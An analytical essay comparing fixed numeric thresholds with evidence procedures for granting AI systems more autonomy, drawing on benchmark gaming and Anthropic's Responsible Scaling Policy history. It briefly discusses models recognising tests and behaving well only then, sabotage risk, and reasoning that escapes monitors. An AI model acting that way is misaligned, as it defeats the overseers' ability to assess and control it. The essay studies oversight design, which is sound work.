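# Fixing Evidence Procedures Instead of Numeric Thresholds for Widening AI Autonomy

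## What is fixed in advance and what is left open

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually widen a system's use in steps. A new model first runs inside the company under close watch, then goes to some customers, then to the public. At some point it may start to work as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself while fewer and fewer people check what it does. Before each step, somebody has to decide that the system is ready. Here, *graduation* means any decision that lets an AI system move to a stage with more autonomy, wider use or fewer constraints.

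A company can decide when an AI system graduates to more autonomy in roughly three ways. It can fix a number, so that the system graduates when it scores, say, 90 percent on a certain test. It can rely on the free judgement of whoever is in charge at the time, based on whatever seems relevant. Or it can fix an *evidence procedure*, which is a set of rules, written beforehand, on who decides, what evidence counts, who must prove what and what happens without proof. The procedure leaves open which tests and scores will serve as proof. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved its safety policy in this direction, from fixed tests to a required argument.

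A numeric threshold chosen two years ago may mean little today, and free judgement makes it easy for a decider under commercial pressure to find reasons to approve. An evidence procedure is meant to constrain the decider without relying on an outdated test. Whether it works depends mostly on how well it prevents *gaming*, which means getting a favourable decision without having the property that the decision is supposed to check.

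### The parts of an evidence procedure

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent writes code changes for a company's hotel-booking website, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. The team responsible for the agent now asks to drop this review so that the agent can deploy code unsupervised.

The company first needs to choose who decides. If the team decides on its own request, the rest of the procedure is a formality, so suppose the decision belongs to the head of operations, who answers for outages and does not report to the team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such frameworks, quotes a similar arrangement from Amazon's framework for its most capable models. When a model exceeds a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the testers report this to the senior vice president for the team that develops the model, the chief security officer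 and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. Amazon still scored only 10 percent on whether designated people advise and challenge management, because its framework lists several reviewers but gives none a clear duty to object.

Then the rules list the evidence that counts. For the booking website, this could be a log of every change the agent wrote in the last sixty days, including those engineers rejected, the result of one test that the head of operations names a week beforehand, and a report from a reviewer in another department assigned to find flaws in the request. A polished demonstration by the team does not count. A company might also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question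 whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

The *burden of proof* settles which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, the engineer stays if the team carries the burden, and the agent goes ahead if the head of operations carries it. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) distinguishes the production burden, which is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, from the persuasion burden, which is how convincing that evidence must be. If the team never hands in the log, it has not met the production burden, and the request fails because the head of operations has nothing to weigh.

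The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. "More likely safe than not" would be a strange standard for the booking website because it allows an almost even chance that the agent is unsafe. The company could instead require evidence strong enough that the head of operations would be surprised if the agent caused more outages next year than the engineers did last year. This standard is vague, but it will still make sense when all of today's coding tests are no longer used.

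The last element is the default, which applies if the proof fails. Here the engineer keeps reading the changes, and the team may ask again in three months. Kaplow points out that the law's defaults vary. Nobody may drive until the state grants permission, whereas people may go about their lives unless the state makes the case for committing them to an institution. A graduation under this procedure works like a driving licence, since it is withheld until the proof succeeds.

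### What numbers do well, and how they fail

The main advantage of a fixed number is that anyone can check it. If the company has promised that the agent will deploy code alone only if it scores above 90 percent on a public test, an engineer, a customer or a journalist can rerun the test and catch a broken promise. They can't check a decision that way if it rests on the head of operations' judgment.

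The standard objection to numeric thresholds is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart claimed that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that her version can't be right as it stands, because Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. It is therefore more useful to ask how, and how badly, a given number stops tracking what it stands for.

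*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The simplest is *regressional*. A score is quality plus noise, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a system that scores two points above the average is, on average, only one point better. Only an exact test avoids this. In the *extremal* case, a relationship that held among ordinary scores breaks down among extreme ones. For example, agents that scored 70 percent may have caused fewer outages than agents that scored 50, but nobody had seen an agent score 98. In the *causal* case, someone raises the score without advancing the goal, as when a teacher drills test-taking skills. In the *adversarial* case, someone with other aims, such as the team that wants to be rid of the engineer, knows the number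 and manipulates it.

The expected damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same basic model, a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, and among the top scorers higher scores go with worse outcomes. Raising the threshold would then make the decision worse. A company that sets a threshold for an AI system will rarely know which kind of error its test has.

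Numeric thresholds can also become obsolete when the technology changes and a criterion stops measuring what people chose it for. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of the kind relevant to the booking website. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and used it to track how well models program autonomously. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support for it. Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found 59.4 percent of them so flawed that even an excellent solver would struggle to pass. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix or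 the exact problem text for some tasks, which showed that they had seen those tasks in training.

These two findings are worse together than alone. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so an agent that solved all the others without recalling answers would score about 84 percent. If the booking company had set its threshold at 90 percent, it would probably have selected for agents that remembered the answers.

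OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI now estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass, a dangerous flaw because it inflates scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

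Even an uncontaminated pass may not mean much for unsupervised deployment. The evaluation group METR reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. (The agents, from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human would.)

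Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the top models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. That count depends on how they modelled test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which widens the error bars. With the full *n*, fewer than one in five benchmarks stay in the same one of their five saturation bins, although the ranking hardly changes. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation alone need not make a threshold unreliable, because if every leading model passes a valid test, perhaps they can all do the task. The problem arises when a test loses its validity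 while its scores are still calculated correctly, a process that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes as depreciation.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice, between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them purely by when their content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards, when somebody judges the act, for a standard. For example, a list of chemicals that factories may not release into the water is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard, because a court must later decide which substances are hazardous.

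Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to use. People can look up what a rule requires, so they follow the law more closely. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore bases the choice on frequency. A rule suits situations that recur often, because it has to be written only once, while a standard suits situations so particular that they may never recur. He adds that giving detail in advance can backfire where people want to evade the law, as with taxes, because they can plan around it.

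An evidence procedure fixes some parts of a graduation decision in advance, as rules, and leaves the metric open, as a standard would. The questions of who decides, who carries the burden of proof and what happens on failure come up in the same form every time, whether the system is a coding agent in 2024 or a very different kind of system in 2028, so it makes sense to answer them once. Which test reveals whether a particular system is safe is nearly a new question each time, and it is also the question where giving details in advance most helps anyone trying to evade the test.

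Kaplow thinks the distinction may be moot for licences, because any decision about future conduct comes before the conduct anyway. That conclusion seems hasty for AI, because the developer builds and trains the system before asking for permission, and a developer who knows the test can shape the system to it. Kaplow also reminds defenders of flexibility that legislatures often revise rules, including detailed ones such as tax codes. A company could likewise keep a numeric threshold and update it every few months. But somebody would have to decide when to update it and to what, and if nothing governs that decision, the company is back to relying on unconstrained judgement.

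### Two errors and ten tests

A decider can give a system more autonomy too early or withhold it needlessly. At the booking company, an agent given more autonomy too early can take the website down on a holiday weekend, and holding one back needlessly keeps engineers busy reviewing changes that were fine. Every part of an evidence procedure shifts the balance between these errors, and a small example shows by how much.

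Suppose an unsafe system passes any one of ten tests with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the team runs all ten and then chooses which one to present, the system needs only one pass to graduate. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent, so it graduates 65 percent of the time. If someone names the test beforehand, it graduates 10 percent of the time. Allowing five fresh attempts at the named test raises that to 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). With a single attempt, a reviewer who independently catches half of the false passes cuts the 10 percent to 5.

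The other error is blocking a safe system. To include it, we assume that a safe system passes any one test with probability 0.9 and that the reviewer wrongly blocks a tenth of the safe systems that pass. Kaplow's method for licensing decisions weighs the harmful acts that a tribunal permits against the benign acts that it forbids, multiplying each by how common it is and how much is at stake. We also assume that one request in ten comes from an unsafe system, and that graduating an unsafe system does fifty times as much harm as graduating a safe one does good.

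| Procedure | Unsafe system graduates | Safe system graduates | Net result over ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team chooses the test after seeing all ten results | 65% | almost 100% | −24 |
| Test named beforehand, one attempt | 10% | 90% | +3.1 |
| Test named beforehand, five attempts | 41% | almost 100% | −11 |
| Test named beforehand, one attempt, plus reviewer | 5% | 81% | +4.8 |

The last column is in units of the benefit from one safe graduation. With these numbers, the loose procedures are worse than never graduating anything, which would score zero. The reviewer is worth including only because an unsafe graduation does so much harm. If that harm were less than about sixteen times the benefit of a safe graduation, the reviewer would lose more benefit by blocking safe systems than it would prevent in harm by catching unsafe ones.

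Real tests are not independent. If all ten share the same blind spot, an unsafe system that passes one passes them all, and choosing a test after seeing the results lets through 10 percent of unsafe systems. At the other extreme, each unsafe system passes exactly one test. Choosing afterwards always finds that test, so every unsafe system gets through. Naming the test beforehand lets through 10 percent in both cases, provided that whoever names it doesn't know which test the system would pass. This is a good argument for naming it beforehand, since nobody has to estimate how the tests are related.

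The effect of retries is harder to predict. A system that gives the same answers to the same questions will fail all five attempts if it fails the first. But if the team tunes the agent after each failure, so that its chance of passing rises from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, an unsafe system has an 85 percent chance of passing at least once. The effect of review also varies. A reviewer who checks for problems the test can't detect could catch nearly all of the false passes, but one who reads only the test result, or was trained by the people who wrote the test, may catch none and leave the false-pass rate at the original 10 percent.

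Something like the first row of the table has happened, but with many systems taking one test instead of one system taking many. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants each had an independent one-in-ten chance of clearing some bar, at least one would clear it 94 percent of the time. Variants of one model resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their proposed remedies don't depend on trusting them. They propose publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private variants,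 for instance at three at a time.

### When to fix what, and what remains to game

A company can write the procedure years ahead, because rules about who carries the burden of proof don't go out of date when models improve. It has to choose the metric shortly before the test, late enough to suit the system being tested but before anyone has seen a result. SWE-Bench Pro went from recommended to retracted in under five months, which suggests choosing the metric weeks rather than years ahead. Researchers in medicine and psychology do much the same when they *preregister* a study, recording their measures and analysis before they know the results, and studies have measured how well this works.

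Late naming can fail if the team has already run the candidate tests in private, because it can then name the one it knows the agent will pass, and the 65 percent applies again. So the decider should name the test, or the team should have to disclose every earlier run. Disclosure helps against retries too, if the rules also limit the number of attempts and make the team wait between them.

A team can game the choice of judge in the same way. Suppose it can sound out three reviewers before choosing one, and each would independently miss half of the false passes. For seven in eight false passes, the team will find at least one reviewer who would approve. The 5 percent in the table then rises to almost 9 percent. Assigning reviewers by rota or by lot would prevent this, but it would not stop everybody on the rota from gradually learning that objecting is bad for their careers.

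It is harder to stop the team from exploiting the wording. The team can call the change a "pilot" instead of a graduation, so that the procedure never starts. It can argue that an agent is still "supervised" if an engineer could in principle look at the changes afterwards. Because the metric is not fixed in advance, the team can also push for a test that sounds relevant but is easy to pass.

The team may also withhold evidence. The sixty-day log may omit an outage that somebody put down to human error, or the team may quietly abandon a trial that was going badly and start the sixty days again. The file would still look complete, and the head of operations couldn't tell from it what was missing. Putting the burden of proof on the team doesn't solve this, and may make it worse, because the team also assembles the record. The reviewer would need direct access to the agent's raw logs, including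 those from abandoned trials.

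## How Anthropic's policy moved from fixed tests to a required argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It governs how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what protections those abilities require, and who decides whether training and deployment go ahead. Anthropic published it in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions. Anthropic began with a numeric threshold, replaced it with an evidence procedure that put the burden of proof on the company, and then gave up much of that burden.

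### An alarm at half the tasks

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before that level's protections were ready.

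Only self-copying had a numeric threshold. Testers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as hiding a backdoor in an open-source language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached ASL-3 if it passed half the tasks. Because passing was a sign of danger, repeated tries made a dangerous model harder to miss, the opposite of the effect retries had at the booking company. On the five sample tasks Anthropic listed, a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would have reached ASL-3 about 77 percent of the time, if its tries were independent.

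The policy also required staff to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality without better training techniques. Anthropic aimed to set the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. A model just below the alarm level could grow at most fourfold before the next test, reaching two-thirds of the dangerous level.

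A company can avoid this kind of alarm by putting little effort into its tests, because a model with poor instructions or no tools fails more tasks. The policy therefore also specified how much effort testing should involve. ASL-3 covered any model that could reach the dangerous abilities with extra training and tools that cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and testers could spend about $1,000 on computing for each attempt.

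The five tasks were placeholders that Anthropic expected to change substantially, and it was still developing its tests for biological weapons. The policy was firmer about how to respond to an alarm. If a test raised one before the protections were ready, training had to stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, they could write a new one, but the Board of Directors had to approve the change to the policy before training resumed.

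### The burden of proof changes sides

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped most of these numbers. The company now had to write a Capability Report that made an "affirmative case" that a model was still well short of each dangerous ability. It had to identify the likeliest ways to do harm with the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills. It also had to show that a realistic attacker couldn't get much more out of the model than the tests had, and forecast how far the model would improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 protections.

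Under version 1.0, a model with inconclusive results could go on training because it had not crossed a test threshold. Version 2.0 put the burden of proof on the company, so inconclusive results counted against it. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months and one large randomised trial later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required proof of danger would probably have left the protections off.

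According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped prespecified tests because they could miss new risks or trigger much too early, and because the most accurate tests changed so often that advance Board approval was impractical. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could predict with confidence how large a buffer should be.

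Anthropic also downgraded the self-copying threshold, the only one with a pass mark, to a "checkpoint" that prompted further testing, because it had come to believe that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 protections. That may well be correct, but the changelog doesn't include the evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether the threshold was too low or had merely become inconvenient.

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted four lapses under the old rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. And some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the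 best of several answers.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because leaving them out makes a model look weaker than it is, which favors the developer. The old policy was also specific enough for someone to notice when the company broke it. Under version 2.0, a missing sixfold buffer would not have been a lapse.

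Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2, on 14 May, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

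### A strong argument, recommended to everyone

Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) called a "voluntary framework", took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had listed the controls that future, more dangerous models would need. Anthropic now considered such lists "overly rigid" and instead asked for "a strong argument" that particular harms would not become significantly more likely. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of biological weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that neither the developer's products nor theft of the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

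This demand is part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company's own plans are in a separate column of the same table, and for the biological weapon it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. So Anthropic does not generally require itself to make the argument that it thinks safety requires. It must still publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, assessing the catastrophic risks from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap listing dated goals.

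The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had tried to avoid a race to the bottom by leaving other companies' language models out of the baseline when it measured how much danger a model added.

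Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy in 2023, led the rewrite. Writing for himself, he says the goals were to make companies work urgently on protections, because falling short of their own published standard would embarrass them, and to try out measures that regulators could later adopt. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Karnofsky thinks the approach partly worked. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to *jailbreak* (trick into giving forbidden help). That required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy.

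Most people took the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it that fast without pausing development, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. He reports that this put pressure on the risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky also expects people who find a rule unreasonable to follow its wording but ignore its purpose, which is an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law.

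His hardest point for defenders of the old policy is that a company may spend years in what he calls the grey zone, unable to show that its models are safe while nobody else can show that they are dangerous. In May 2025, being in this zone required a set of protections that Anthropic could build. At the next level, it might require a pause of several years on inconclusive evidence, which he thinks the rest of the world would see as crying wolf.

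This is a good argument against making the pause the penalty for failing to prove safety, but a weaker one against having any penalty. Karnofsky's own success story comes from a demanding requirement that the company could meet, which suggests that the problem was standards nobody could reach. Anthropic could have kept the burden of proof and attached a milder consequence. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the Board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability, which would work.

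### How a Risk Report gets approved

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November. Under it, company specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the criticism go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and deployment. They can overrule the critics, but they must pass on the internal criticism with the report.

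The report goes to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, normally after the decision. Version 2.0 required the two executives to inform both bodies before going ahead with a deployment, but version 3.4 requires them only to do so promptly after approving the report.

The reports also come out on a fixed schedule, so a model can graduate between two of them. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If it concludes that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to use the model internally still looks reasonable. The published argument for internal use may therefore come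 after the graduation it is meant to justify.

The Board and the Trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. But the executives need this argument only if they judge the overall risk from such systems to be high. If they judge it to be low, they can approve the report themselves. Karnofsky complained that the old thresholds gave the company a reason to understate risk, and this rule preserves a smaller version of that incentive.

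A report must have outside review if it both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves so much out of its public version that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewer. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have close personal ties to anyone there.

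The reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the CEO and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says it may later require the review to finish before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic has done more than its rules require. It showed METR almost all of its August report on automated research, although it had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future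 models.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural promises. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that each report came out on time and reached the right people even if every argument in it was bad. Judging the arguments is left to separate outside reviewers, and the policy often doesn't require any. Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, Anthropic is assessing its own work.

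Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what these arguments look like. Its case on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models the report covers, and its own alignment tests. None of them alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

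Four moderate findings can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of four, together they cut them by a factor of 256. If they share a weakness, together they may cut the odds by little more than a factor of four. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could be such a weakness, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would make several of these findings misleading at once. The report lists this possibility among its limitations. Unlike a bare score, a written case lets readers find and challenge such a dependence, but only someone with access to the underlying evidence can settle the dispute.

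The August report also disclosed an embarrassing failure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters against bioweapons requests were off for those chats over 11 months, and that the August report downgraded the February report's verdict. Anthropic must now report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, a duty meant to reveal failures like this one. The two executives had therefore approved the February report based on inaccurate information.

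### What can still force a stop

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay, both limited to highly capable models. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

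If instead one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, the first because the competitor is close and the second because it is careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company also expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies, and will have to use its judgement. Inconclusive evidence meant stronger protections under version 2.0, but under version 3.4 inconclusive evidence about competitors means that neither promise clearly applies, so the company may go ahead.

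The promise to keep the ASL-3 protections has no such conditions, but there is also no penalty for breaking it. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep its unconditional promises. The failure of the filters did not settle the question, because the policy requires the company to report such a lapse but not to stop anything.

People can still stop a model. The Board or the Trust can refuse to approve a report that depends on marginal risk. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold a model back, and since version 3.1 the policy has expressly allowed Anthropic to pause in cases that the two promises don't cover. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, which looks like a veto. But the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the CEO, and nothing in it protects the officer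 from dismissal.

Critics of version 3.0 object that its flexibility removed what bound the company. They expect a developer under pressure to find reasons for doing what it wants, so they want it to commit firmly while it still can. Karnofsky calls this worry fair, within limits, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped that language.

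However, the old commitment was weaker than its opening line suggested. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. A company in a close race could often have used that exception.

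The critics are therefore right that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in the cases that matter most, but they probably overrate the old pause requirement. The greater loss is the default that applied in May 2025, when Anthropic had to act because it could not prove its case.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Keeping the promise and then invoking the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk, so they prefer that it openly admit the promise is gone. They value the Risk Reports especially because these cover models that a company uses only internally. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and they leave open whether the change will be good overall.

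The Roadmap somewhat supports Karnofsky's belief that goals without penalties can still drive work. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. It had also said from the start that it was moderately confident of reaching the goal, so this success is little evidence of what would happen with a goal that seriously delayed a product.

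### Who can change the rules

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decisions under the policy, also propose changes to it. The Board approves changes after consulting the Trust, which can object but can't block them. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to respond.

Board approval is a real constraint, and some changes have tightened the rules, such as version 3.2's addition of the Trust's power to demand an outside review. Others have loosened them. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest of that group a minimally redacted copy. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both reworded the automated-research threshold, which decides when outside review is compulsory and when the promises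 to delay can apply. Anthropic said both changes were meant to express its original intent better.

An amendment of this kind does the most damage when it comes just as the old wording is about to constrain Anthropic. The company could reduce that danger by adopting a rule that no amendment applies to a model already under assessment. It could still correct a bad threshold, but only for later models.

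Anthropic has also made commitments outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its CEO, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They might see the abandoned trials and raw logs that a team could leave out of its own file. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise this and other voluntary steps over time. The company is also planning a separate framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end their access without amending the policy or asking the Board to approve a change.

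## The factor-of-two threshold for automated AI research and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy still contains one numeric threshold, for automated AI research, which the company crosses when AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR calls this threshold an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that it had not reached the threshold, then told investors in November that it had.

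### What has to double

Anthropic reworded the threshold in July, and it now has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

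In the policy's own example, doubling the rate of progress turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. Yearly gains multiply, so two years at the old rate give 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. A company that achieves this in one year is moving twice as fast.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress is much harder than making each researcher twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Suppose capability normally grows ninefold a year, with each contributing a factor of three. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. If training compute still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three years' worth of improvements in one. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing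 power for experiments matter equally, so finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty. By the same arithmetic, doubling every researcher's speed would raise the overall pace by only about 20 percent.

Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold therefore depends on which quantity is measured. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), who is also at METR but was writing for himself, notes that Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is of the same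 quality, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Neither figure shows that Anthropic crossed the threshold, and a policy loosely worded as "doubling research speed" would let the company pick whichever figure suited it.

### Sixteen employees and a questionnaire

METR's reviews began with a 2025 pilot on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work at Anthropic or elsewhere. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was low. The reviewers had read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Their main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could be reasoning "instinctually" towards bad ends without writing anything a monitor would catch.

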